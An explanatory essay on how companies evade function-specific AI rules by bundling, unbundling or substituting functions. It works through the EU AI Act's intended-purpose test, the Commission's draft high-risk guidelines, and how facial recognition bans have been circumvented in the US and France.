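# Bundling and unbundling AI capabilities to avoid function-specific rules

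## Function-specific rules and how repackaged products escape them

A function-specific rule is a law that applies to a product because of what the product does or what its maker intends it to do. Examples include rules on software that identifies faces, diagnoses disease or ranks job applicants. A legislature could instead base its rules on a company's size or the computing power behind a model. Much AI law is function-specific, and the largest example is the EU AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page describes it as setting rules for "specific uses of AI". The Act's heavier duties apply to software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams or rates a borrower's credit, but not to most other software.

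Legislators like function-specific rules because they target a known harm and leave other uses alone. The European Commission starts from the view that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so a rule for all of them would mostly burden harmless products. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accordingly call the scope of the Act's high-risk category "limited and proportionate".

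EU legislators also have a constitutional reason to regulate specific functions, because banning a technology interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business, and they have to justify that interference. When they amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, they defended the ban as "closely tailored". According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and companies may keep developing the general ability to generate images. A ban on image generators would have covered the same harm but also prohibited every lawful image tool.

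The drawback of a precise, function-specific rule is that it covers only products that fit its description of the function, and the people who design a product have a good deal of control over whether it fits.

### Bundling, unbundling and substitution

Under an invented rule, anyone who sells a system that identifies people by comparing their faces with a stored database must test it for errors, and any shop that uses one must tell its customers. An invented company sells shops such a system. A camera photographs each person at the door, software compares the face with a list of people the shop has banned, and a guard gets an alert when there is a match. The company can change the product in three ways.

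**Bundling** means placing the regulated function inside a broader product. The company adds face matching to a store management suite that also counts stock, measures queues and dims the lights. The guard still gets alerts about the same people, but the company can now truthfully say it sells "store management software". Whether the rule applies depends on whether it covers whole products or each function inside them.

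**Unbundling** means dividing the function among parts, models or firms. The company now sells only a camera that turns each face into a list of numbers. A different firm sells a search service that finds the closest match to any list of numbers, and its other customers use it for songs and product photographs. The shop keeps its own list of banned people and runs its own program for sending alerts. Together, these parts identify people at the door, but nobody sells the system that the rule describes.

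**Substitution** means reaching the same result by a method the definition does not name. The company stops using faces and recognises returning visitors by their walk, or by their build and clothing. The effect on the visitor is the same, but a rule about faces no longer covers the product.

Bundling and unbundling exploit the fact that a regulator has to apply a rule to some product, and the seller decides how much that product includes. Substitution exploits the way the rule describes the method, so it needs a different fix. Replacing "faces" with "any feature of the body or behaviour" brings the camera that recognises people by their walk under the rule, but does nothing about the store management suite. A company can also combine these changes, for instance by hiding a substitute method inside a suite.

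Bundling has a precedent outside AI. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) recounts legal scholar Kristelia García's example of Pandora, an internet radio company that bought a traditional broadcast station. The purchase let Pandora recategorise itself from a digital platform to a mixed-use company and so lower its music royalties. The statute did not forbid this, but it was not written with the idea in mind that an internet company might buy a station to change its royalty rate.

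The evidence for the unbundling of AI systems is thinner. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes a scenario in which a regulator strictly regulates AI that makes decisions about hiring, credit or public services. Firms respond by splitting each decision among pre-filtering models, recommendation systems, human reviewers and later checks, so that each component alone stays below the regulatory threshold. The scenario is plausible but hypothetical.

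### Three cases that look alike from outside

A regulator cannot tell from the store management suite alone whether the company designed it to escape the rule. The company may instead have sold shop software for ten years and added face matching last spring because its customers wanted everything on one screen. Unbundling can also be innocent. Programmers split software into modules that they can test, replace or buy from a specialist, and most do so without considering the law.

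Legislators may also have meant to leave the product out. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is a clear example. Under the Act, AI that serves as a "safety component" of certain regulated products, such as lifts or toys, can count as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council judged the old definition too vague and likely to cover more than the risks justified. They narrowed it so that software used only for things like user assistance, convenience or service efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer who adds such a convenience feature to a lift and skips the high-risk duties is relying on an exclusion the legislators intended.

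These histories call for different responses. Deliberate avoidance calls for enforcement, perhaps supported by an anti-circumvention rule, which lets an authority look past a product's form. If an ordinary design falls outside the rule but still causes the harm the rule was meant to prevent, the definition is wrong and should be corrected. A boundary that legislators drew on purpose needs no change unless evidence shows they put it in the wrong place. In that case, it is more honest to reopen the question than to stretch the wording.

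Motive is hard to prove, though an investigator can look at when the company changed the product, what its staff wrote to one another, and whether the change makes business sense without the rule. The camera identifies shoppers whether or not the seller meant to avoid the rule. A rule that took effect only on proof of bad intent would leave shoppers unprotected when a seller repackaged its product for ordinary business reasons. Most of the effort therefore has to go into defining the function the rule covers, and only some into catching deliberate evasion.

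### Regulatory arbitrage

Legal scholars call the deliberate kind regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer developed a full theory of it in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). According to Pollman, he defines it as manipulating a deal's structure to exploit a gap between the deal's economic substance and the way regulation treats it. Fleischer's example is a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though incorporating in Delaware would keep its managers under better control. The move changes the company's legal form but leaves its business essentially the same.

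Pollman distinguishes this jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal categories for activities that do much the same thing. Pandora's radio station and the repackaged shop camera are examples of categorical arbitrage.

Fleischer notes that such planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. The camera company avoids paying for error tests and losing sales to customer notices, but it must pay for the redesign and accept any loss of accuracy. A drafter can make the redesign less attractive by lightening the duties, which shrinks the savings, and by tying the definition to what happens to the person at the door, which raises the costs because the surest way out is then to stop identifying people. Software makes the problem worse because it is cheap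 to redesign. Pandora had to buy a radio station, whereas a software company may only have to move a feature from one program to another.

Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap in regulatory cost between economically equivalent transactions. In financial arbitrage, by contrast, traders who exploit a price difference push the two prices together until the opportunity disappears. If Partnoy is right, repackaging a product to escape a badly drawn definition will remain advantageous until someone redraws the definition.

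Pollman quotes the legal scholar Jordan Barry's view that rules which accurately track economic substance leave nothing to arbitrage. That is true almost by definition, but substance is difficult to write down. A definition by form is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A definition by result, such as "any method of recognising banned customers", is harder to avoid but covers things nobody meant to regulate, like a guard with a good memory and a wall of photographs. Most drafting choices for AI rules are attempts to find a tolerable compromise between the two.

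Not every rule fails. In a summary for the University of Oxford (2019) law faculty's blog, Pollman asks why arbitrage is not more common when the law has so many gaps, and lists the constraints Fleischer identified: legal limits, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. In the paper itself she adds public disapproval, which can make an aggressive strategy cost more than it saves. Some arbitrage does good, for example by showing a legislature that it treats similar businesses differently for no reason. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that the term has become a catch-all for legal avoidance of every sort, and that such broad use encourages the belief that all regulation is futile.

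In 1996, the legal scholar Leo Katz gave the name "avoision" to conduct that could be either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the word to the AI Act. It sorts the strategies open to firms by what is in dispute: whether the Act covers an activity at all, whether an exemption applies, or whether the activity belongs in a category with heavier scrutiny. If the shop camera were sold in Europe, it would mostly raise the third question. The taxonomy describes possible strategies and does not count how often firms have used them.

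### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act mixes function-specific rules with other rules and divides duties between two main roles. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the invented example, the camera company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

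Under Article 25, a shop takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth prohibition covers non-consensual sexual images.

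Below the prohibitions come high-risk systems, which the Act allows subject to requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and documentation. A system can become high-risk by either of two routes:

- **The product route (Article 6(1) and Annex I).** The system is a safety component of a product under listed EU product legislation, or is itself such a product, and that legislation requires a third party to assess the product before sale.
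- **The listed-use route (Article 6(2) and Annex III).** The provider intends the system for a use on the Act's own list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. An exemption, often called the filter, takes out systems that do only minor tasks within a listed use.

Both routes turn largely on intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind according to its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

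General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A company that places such a model on the market therefore has duties regardless of what its customers do with it. If a customer builds a CV sorter on the model, the CV sorter is itself subject to the high-risk rules.

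Different parts of the Act start to apply on different dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists these dates as amended in 2026.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; the ninth from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
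| High-risk systems, regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The two high-risk dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards that providers need and the national bodies that check compliance were late. The standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament briefing. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

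Because of the delay, no provider has yet had to meet the Act's high-risk duties, so every account of how firms will restructure their products around them is a forecast. Evidence of how firms behave under function-specific rules has to come from fields where such rules have been in force longer, such as biometrics, medical devices and export controls.

A drafter makes decisions in a rough order, because each one narrows the next. The drafter first chooses the fact that brings a product under the rule, then defines the function precisely enough to enforce and broadly enough to cover substitutes. The next step is to decide what unit the rule applies to when a regulated function is inside a larger product, when parts matter only together, and when several modules share a decision. Only after that can the drafter settle how the rule treats general-purpose models and agents, where no single function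 stands out and several firms may supply the parts. Finally, the drafter tests the draft against products designed to evade it, while there is still time to change the wording.

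## Choosing what brings a product under the rule

Every function-specific rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings a product under the rule. A drafter has five to choose from: what the provider intends the product for, what the product can do, what it mainly does, what somebody actually does with it, and who makes or uses it. The choice determines what an inspector must look at and how early they can look. It also affects which kind of repackaging will take a product outside the rule.

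| Trigger | What it covers | What it misses | Who can check it, and when | Does bundling avoid it? | Does unbundling avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Products whose provider offers them for the regulated use | Uses that the provider leaves out or excludes on paper | Anyone with the manuals and sales material, before sale | No, if one regulated purpose among several is enough | Yes, if each part has a modest purpose of its own |
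| Capability | Anything able to perform the function | Abilities that appear only when someone combines the parts | Testers with access to the product, before sale | No | Yes, unless testers examine the parts together |
| Main function | Products that do little else | A regulated function inside a larger product | A regulator who weighs the functions against one another, before sale | Yes | Often |
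| Actual use | The function wherever somebody performs it | Products that nobody has yet put to the regulated use | The user, or an inspector on a visit, once use has begun | No | Rarely, because the user joins the parts |
| Identity of maker or user | The products of a named kind of maker, or those that a named kind of user runs | The same function in other hands | Anyone with a company register or a contract, before sale for makers and usually later for users | No | Yes, if the task can move to an outsider |

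A product may be able to do more than its maker intends. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical shop camera markets it only for counting visitors, but the software could also match faces if a shop switched that feature on. A rule based on intended purpose would not cover the camera as marketed, while a rule based on capability would cover both the camera and any laptop that can run face-matching software. A drafter who chooses capability therefore needs a threshold or a list of exceptions. Testing can show that a product is able to identify a face, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester may have used the wrong method.

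A trigger based on a product's main function is the easiest to avoid by bundling. The seller of the store management suite can keep adding features until face matching is a minor one. US export controls on memory chips also use a main-function test, based on "dominant function". Such tests can be more useful inside an exemption. The AI Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for fraud detection. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission accepts the exception only where detecting fraud is the system's main intended purpose. A lender therefore cannot add a small fraud check to a credit-scoring tool and claim the exception for the whole tool.

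Actual use is the trigger closest to the harm because it depends on whether shoppers are identified, regardless of how the product was marketed. It also works well when several firms sell parts of a product. A shop that combines a camera, a search service and an alert program is identifying people, even if none of its suppliers is. However, nobody can inspect a use before it starts, so most of the duties fall on the user. A shop with four employees can put up a notice, but it is poorly placed to measure the error rate of another company's software.

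A rule can apply based on an organisation's identity, which is easy to check. It can name police forces or banks, for example, and some proposals for frontier AI would regulate the developing company as a whole. But two organisations can then do the same thing to the same person under different rules.

A law can use more than one trigger. The AI Act uses capability and intended purpose, and some of its high-risk entries also depend on who the user is.

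### How the AI Act defines intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. Evidence of this purpose is found in the provider's instructions for use, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which falls outside the intended purpose.

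According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the provider must classify its own system before putting it on the market. Market surveillance authorities supervise the result. A high-risk system must meet the requirements when it goes on the market, even if no customer has used it yet. An inspector can therefore act before anyone is harmed, but has to work largely from documents the provider wrote. Sales material also changes after launch, so an authority that read the file only once would miss a later campaign aimed at recruiters.

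Bundling does not help a provider much here, because the Commission asks whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, even if it also includes others. In the Commission's example, software that assesses companies' credit from their balance sheets falls outside the credit-scoring entry, which protects natural persons. If the provider also intends the software for assessing individuals, the entry applies, even if it mostly assesses companies. Unbundling is more of a threat, since each supplier can truthfully describe a modest purpose. The Commission addresses this by assessing split architectures as a whole.

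A provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by adding human oversight. If a recruiter approves a system's ranking of job applicants, the ranking still serves the same purpose. Human involvement matters only when the provider claims the Act's exemption for minor tasks, known as the filter, and then only as evidence that the system's task is minor. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, objects that several examples in the European Commission's draft guidance wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the category, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

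For recruitment, the draft comes closer to a test based on actual use. DLA Piper reads the key test as whether a tool materially influences a decision about a person, which depends more on the tool's role in practice than on its label. But a provider must classify the tool before anyone uses it, so the provider has to predict how much recruiters will rely on it.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

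Vague descriptions are harder to deal with. If a company sells an assistant that "helps with any task", its documents name none of the listed uses, so on a literal reading the assistant has no high-risk purpose. A provider could then avoid the rule by bundling as many capabilities as possible without specifying what they are for.

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines rules out that approach. The European Commission would look at contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as the material named in the Act's definition. If this material presents a system as "broadly applicable" to all kinds of tasks and settings, without consistently restricting its purpose or excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially where those uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. An exclusion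 in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or positioning promotes the excluded use. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its material.

Two days after publication, Smith (2026) noted in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

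The draft is dated 19 May 2026, and the Commission took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. There was no sign of a final version by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists recent developments under the Act, including a draft template for fundamental rights assessments, but does not mention that these guidelines were adopted. The law firm Slaughter and May found no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect, while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded says the final version is scheduled for the end of 2026. The May draft is therefore the version to use for now, though its wording may still change.

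Three invented companies show how paragraph 12 works. Alder, Birch and Cedar sell the same assistant, built on the same model and equally good at ranking job applicants.

- **Alder** advertises its assistant for any task in any office and never mentions recruitment. Its assistant is high-risk, because the documents present it as broadly applicable and exclude nothing.
- **Birch** bans recruitment in its terms of service, but its website shows a personnel manager using the assistant to shortlist candidates. The ban fails, and the assistant is high-risk.
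- **Cedar** excludes every high-risk use in its contracts, manuals, usage policy and technical file, and none of its advertisements suggests one. Its assistant stays outside. Under paragraph 77, a system whose intended purpose does not encompass a listed use cannot be high-risk by the listed-use route.

Cedar's assistant can still rank applicants as well as Alder's. When an Alder customer uses Alder's assistant to rank applicants, that use is part of the intended purpose, but when a Cedar customer does the same with Cedar's, it is either misuse or a new purpose for which the customer is responsible. Both uses are equally foreseeable, and they are treated differently only because the providers describe their products differently.

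Because of the exclusion, Cedar gives up advertising to recruiters, lenders and public authorities. In Fleischer's terms, this is a transaction cost, to be weighed against the savings from avoiding the high-risk duties. The cost may be small, because employers already know that a general assistant can read CVs, and some will buy Cedar's without encouragement. Paragraph 12 is therefore strong against a company that openly seeks high-risk customers, but much weaker against one that is content to accept them without advertising to them.

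### The dispute over general-purpose systems

Some critics doubt that intended purpose can work for general-purpose systems. Claire Boine and David Rolnick raised this objection in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The concept suits a product that does one job, because its maker can state the context and conditions of use, but the maker of a general assistant cannot list them all. One could conclude that the assistant has no high-risk purpose, that it has every high-risk purpose it can serve, or that each customer gives it a purpose.

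DLA Piper starts from the view that the customer defines a system's purpose by choosing its specific use, and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this, but that paragraph 12 complicates it by in effect presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes until its provider excludes them. Excluding them may be difficult for the many providers that openly promote their systems for recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions.

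Business groups warned that the draft could put general-purpose AI (GPAI) in the high-risk category, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, makes the fullest version of their case. Its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), contends that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category".

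BSA wants the law to regulate how a general tool is used rather than the tool itself. It argues that the tool's maker does not choose how customers use it and may not be able to see what they do. Whenever a customer decides on a use such as evaluating job applicants, BSA would treat that decision as a change of intended purpose under Article 25, which makes the customer the provider of a high-risk system. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) adds that regulators and users would then have a single accountable party to deal with.

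In that later paper, BSA also argues that paragraph 12 turns the purpose test into a capability test, because no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use. It asks the Commission to remove the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. BSA is right about companies like Alder, since when the documents exclude nothing, the assistant's capabilities largely determine which listed uses count. But it is wrong about Cedar, whose assistant has the same capability and is classified differently. Removing the sentence would also achieve less than BSA hopes, because the sentence before it already deems high-risk uses to be included. Without the mention of feasibility, that rule would be, if anything, broader.

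The paragraph is defended by abeldantas, a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which is a group of outside experts who advise the Commission. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas argues that the paragraph applies to systems whose providers present them as able to do anything and set no genuine limits, not to every capable model. Providers could set such limits, on this view, because they already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. abeldantas adds that a provider who thinks a listed use is harmless should say so openly and ask for the list to be changed. One candidate is student grading, where careful use of a model might be fairer than current practice.

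A request to compare two CVs is harder to screen than a request for bomb instructions, whose wording reveals the danger. The CV request might come from a recruiter, a careers adviser or a student practising for interviews, and only the recruiter is selecting someone for a job. Refusing all such requests would block many harmless uses, and if the model were set up to check who the user was, the provider would have to rely on the user's answer. Technical limits are more realistic where the provider controls the setting. For instance, it can decline to build a connection to recruitment software.

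Paragraph 12 does not clearly require a provider to stop high-risk uses in practice, though both BSA and abeldantas write as though it did. As worded, it requires the instructions, contracts and sales material to limit or exclude those uses, and a company like Cedar can change these without altering its software. The Commission could settle the point by adding a worked example to the paragraph. BSA's most useful suggestion on this point is its July request for examples of contractual limits that suffice.

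BSA does not mention a drawback of leaving the duties with customers. A provider can test once, for thousands of customers, how its assistant ranks applicants, whereas an employer who becomes a provider under Article 25 must answer for a model it did not build and probably cannot inspect. It is also unclear when an employer becomes a provider. CDT Europe asked the European Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities, and DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, wants more certainty about intended purpose and the division of responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

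A drafter starting afresh could combine intended purpose with actual use. A consistent exclusion would keep a product outside the rule when it is sold, but the exclusion would lapse if the provider did nothing after learning, from customer accounts or usage records, that customers regularly used the product for an excluded purpose. This responds to BSA's point about visibility, since a provider would be responsible only for uses it knew about. But it would also give providers a reason not to look, so the rule would need a modest duty to check. A company that releases its model for anyone to download would have little to check, so in that case the burden would stay with the user.

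### Whom the user acts for

Some entries on the Act's list depend on who the user is. The entries on public authorities cover systems intended for use by the authorities or "on their behalf". Without that last phrase, a police force could avoid the high-risk rules by hiring a private company to run the software. This would be unbundling between organisations, with no change to the software. The European Commission says the phrase is meant to stop providers from circumventing the rules by marketing a system only to certain customers when the risk to people's rights is the same.

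Under paragraphs 79 to 81 of the draft, a private firm acts on behalf of an authority if the authority has delegated an activity to it, wholly or in part, or has asked it to support such activities in specific cases. The firm acts on its own behalf if it does the work voluntarily or because the law requires it to.

The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering. Because the duty is the firm's own, its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. Suppose the police instead asked the firm to run the same kind of software on a suspect's accounts. The firm would then be acting on behalf of the police, and a system intended for that work would be high-risk if the task matched one of the listed police uses. The software and its effect on the client could be the same in both cases.

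An inspector can usually establish who asked for the work from a contract or letter. But the provider must classify the system before sale, when it cannot know which customers the police will later approach, so it can only go by the customers and tasks it has in mind.

The line also leaves a gap where a state assigns detective work to private firms by statute instead of by contract. The credit-scoring entry does not protect the accounting firm's client either. DLA Piper notes that money-laundering checks are not covered by the fraud exception but often fall outside the entry anyway, because they do not normally assess creditworthiness. A drafter could close the gap by covering anyone who must report the results to a public authority. That would include accountants and banks that run routine checks on ordinary customers, so the drafter would first need to decide whether those checks call for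 the same duties as police work.

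## Defining the function: what facial recognition rules show

Once a drafter has chosen a trigger, the rule must describe the function, and a single noun or verb can decide what escapes it, as rules on facial recognition show. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using the technology. More than a dozen cities followed, and French law does not allow it in public places. Police forces and their suppliers have therefore had years to find out what such wording leaves out.

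### Tracking people without their faces

Veritone, an American video analytics company, sells a tool called Track that finds people in recorded footage without comparing their faces. An operator specifies body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing or accessories, and Track finds the people who match. It can then follow one person across several cameras and arrange the sightings on a timeline. Police can load footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and home doorbell cameras. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025), Track had 400 customers by May 2025, including universities and state and local police departments. Federal prosecutors had used it since August 2024.

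Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told the magazine that Track came from the question "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in identifying criminals. Regulators rarely see a motive stated so plainly. But he also pointed out that Track works when a face is hidden or out of view, so it would make commercial sense even in a city with no ban.

Veritone advertises Track as a way to follow a person "without using biometric data" in places such as stations, stadiums and hospitals. Whether that is true depends on the definition of "biometric data". Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told MIT Technology Review that American laws often use the phrase without defining it clearly. It generally refers to lasting characteristics such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and not to clothing, but body size is a borderline case. The Marshall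 Project (2025) concluded that Track evades most of the laws because it does not rely on biometric data. Extending a rule from faces to any feature of the body or behaviour would cover Track's use of build and hair, but an officer could still search for someone by their coat and backpack.

The ACLU objects that Track can produce much the same result as facial recognition. Wessler gives the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, so their profile stays the same from day to day. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replies that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video faster, not a general surveillance tool. Wessler disputes that it only speeds up existing work, because police can now search footage with no visible faces that they would previously have ignored. Track lets an officer search ten hours of video from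 the street outside a robbed shop, which fits Gacek's description, but it also lets an officer load weeks of footage from dozens of sources, which fits it much less well.

MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police were using Track in places that ban facial recognition. Steelberg expected Track to work on live video within a year, but Intel's *VeritoneTrack* page, updated in July 2026, still describes a tool for recorded video.

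Other companies now offer similar searches. Flock, best known for its number-plate cameras, has a search tool called FreeForm that can find people as well as vehicles by their visual characteristics (Chemello 2026, *Surprise, Surprise*). 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes at least hundreds of police searches for people, including one for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches included race or signs of political affiliation. Flock told Crimmins (2026), in *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*, that searches must relate to visible elements such as shirt colour, "not a biometric template", and that it blocks searches about race, skin tone or ethnicity. The two accounts are compatible if Flock added the block after the searches took place, or if officers typed such words and got no results. Crimmins adds that Axon and Motorola have the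 same or similar technology.

A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, does not require a description of the person. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing a *WIRED* investigation, that police can search for people by their movements without a number plate, a name or a crime. A ban on searching for people by appearance, passed in response to Track, would not cover this tool.

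### Searches run by someone else

A city's ban on police use of facial recognition can still allow officers to receive a match from another organisation. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 local bans in early 2021. Officials in six of the cities said police could still get information from facial recognition through other agencies or private businesses. This is unbundling between organisations, since one runs the search and another acts on the result.

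Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts activities related to databases and technology that "another government entity" operates. A council member who voted for it under protest said, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Alameda, California, an assistant city manager testified that the city could still turn to the FBI during a crime spree, although it would not pay for the technology or seek it directly.

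Payment would be a poor test because police can get searches without spending money. In 2025, according to The Marshall Project, Milwaukee's police department was considering giving a company 2.5 million photos in return for search licences worth $24,000.

Even a strict ban can be read in different ways. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said the department could use facial recognition matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's ban forbids police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions. On Marlow's reading, an officer who spends an hour following up a match breaks the ban. The chief's reading is harder to reconcile with a rule about resources, but a sentence on the use of information from outside sources could have prevented the dispute.

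San Francisco's ordinance prohibits departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using facial recognition technology or "any information obtained from" it, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The wording soon mattered when the city's police circulated a photo of a shooting suspect and a regional intelligence centre outside the city's jurisdiction sent back a name it had found with face-matching software. City officials insisted that the ban prevented the police from using the name. The police said that several officers had already recognised the suspect, and a spokesperson said the department could not use such identifications in future.

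The San Francisco wording covers the result whatever its source, but applying it requires knowing what that source was. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can find it difficult to trace how a tip originated. In Miami, arrest reports recorded only that officers had identified protesters by "investigative means". A ban on using matches therefore needs a duty to record how each identification was made. The AI Act requires police who run biometric searches on recorded footage to document each use in the police file.

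In 2020, Portland, Oregon, extended its facial recognition ban to restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. The Oregon Bankers Association had asked for an exception so that banks could use the technology to give police evidence about robberies, which would have again let police benefit from facial recognition through private businesses. The city kept an exception for organisations that say they need the technology to comply with federal, state or local law, such as the customs agency at the airport.

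### Face recognition inside other products

French police acquired a banned function through a software update. Since 2015, investigators at the interior ministry have used software from companies such as BriefCam to search recorded video for a vehicle, an object or a person who fits a description. In November 2023, the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police had been using BriefCam's facial recognition illegally and without oversight for eight years (Cornet and Baudry, 2024, *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*). The French data protection authority, the CNIL, opened an inspection the following month.

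The CNIL's findings are narrower than the allegation. According to CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), staff at the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service said that BriefCam had added a "facial recognition" function in a 2022 update without any request from the ministry. They reported using it once, during the riots of summer 2023. The CNIL ruled that use illegal. The gendarmerie had removed its copy of the software two months before inspectors arrived, so they could not examine it, and the figure of one use rests on staff statements and documents. The CNIL also inspected eight municipalities and found no use of facial recognition, although CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) announced formal notices to six of them over other breaches.

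The gendarmerie's staff argued that the facial recognition function hardly deserved its name. They said it performed worse than the face search in the national police records system, and that an operator could even give it a photo of someone's back. In their view, it worked more like "appearance similarity", a function that BriefCam had offered before the update. An internal ministry document seemed to contradict them. Still, the two functions are similar in use, because in both an investigator selects a person and the program returns similar-looking people. The investigator may not be able to tell from the screen whether the program compares faces, but under French law that determines whether the processing is prohibited in principle.

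The CNIL found two separate breaches, the search in 2023 and the ministry's failure to prevent use of a function that seemed to be switched on by default. The head of the national police had reminded units in February 2023 that facial recognition was forbidden, but the CNIL did not consider that sufficient. It suggested that an administrator disable the function and that the software send an automatic alert if anyone switched it back on. Ideally, the ministry would use a version without the function, which BriefCam planned to supply. The CNIL ordered the minister to remove or restrict the function, and the ministry promised to comply, as Biometric Update reported.

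San Francisco's ban had the opposite fault, because it covered devices that nobody had meant to prohibit. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition*, the city had issued employees with Apple devices that unlock by recognising the owner's face, and officials apparently forgot this. Since the ordinance forbade departments to obtain or keep the technology as well as to use it, a department could break it just by having such a phone. The city's supervisors amended the ordinance in December 2019, and the change was to take effect the following January if the mayor signed it.

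The amendment depends on whether a product is "critically necessary". Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) warned that this phrase could be stretched after a mass tragedy or a rise in violent crime. Necessity is also the wrong test, because a phone that checks only its owner's face is harmless whether or not the city needs it, and a department could call a video search program critically necessary while leaving its face search switched on. The CNIL's approach suits programs like BriefCam better, because it removes the unlawful function and lets investigators keep the lawful ones. For phones, a drafter can exclude from the definition any comparison between a person and that person's own stored image.

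### The AI Act's definitions

The AI Act's high-risk category covers "remote biometric identification", meaning systems intended to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The category excludes verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, so it leaves out phones that use face recognition to unlock.

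The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law. The data must result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but need not be enough to identify the person. The European Commission's draft guidelines accordingly mention gait, voice and typing rhythm alongside faces and fingerprints, and include examples that show where the boundaries lie.

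| System | Remote biometric identification? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a person with a red scarf | No | A scarf is not biometric data |
| Tracks a suspect by clothing colour and body outline | No | It neither extracts nor matches biometric features |
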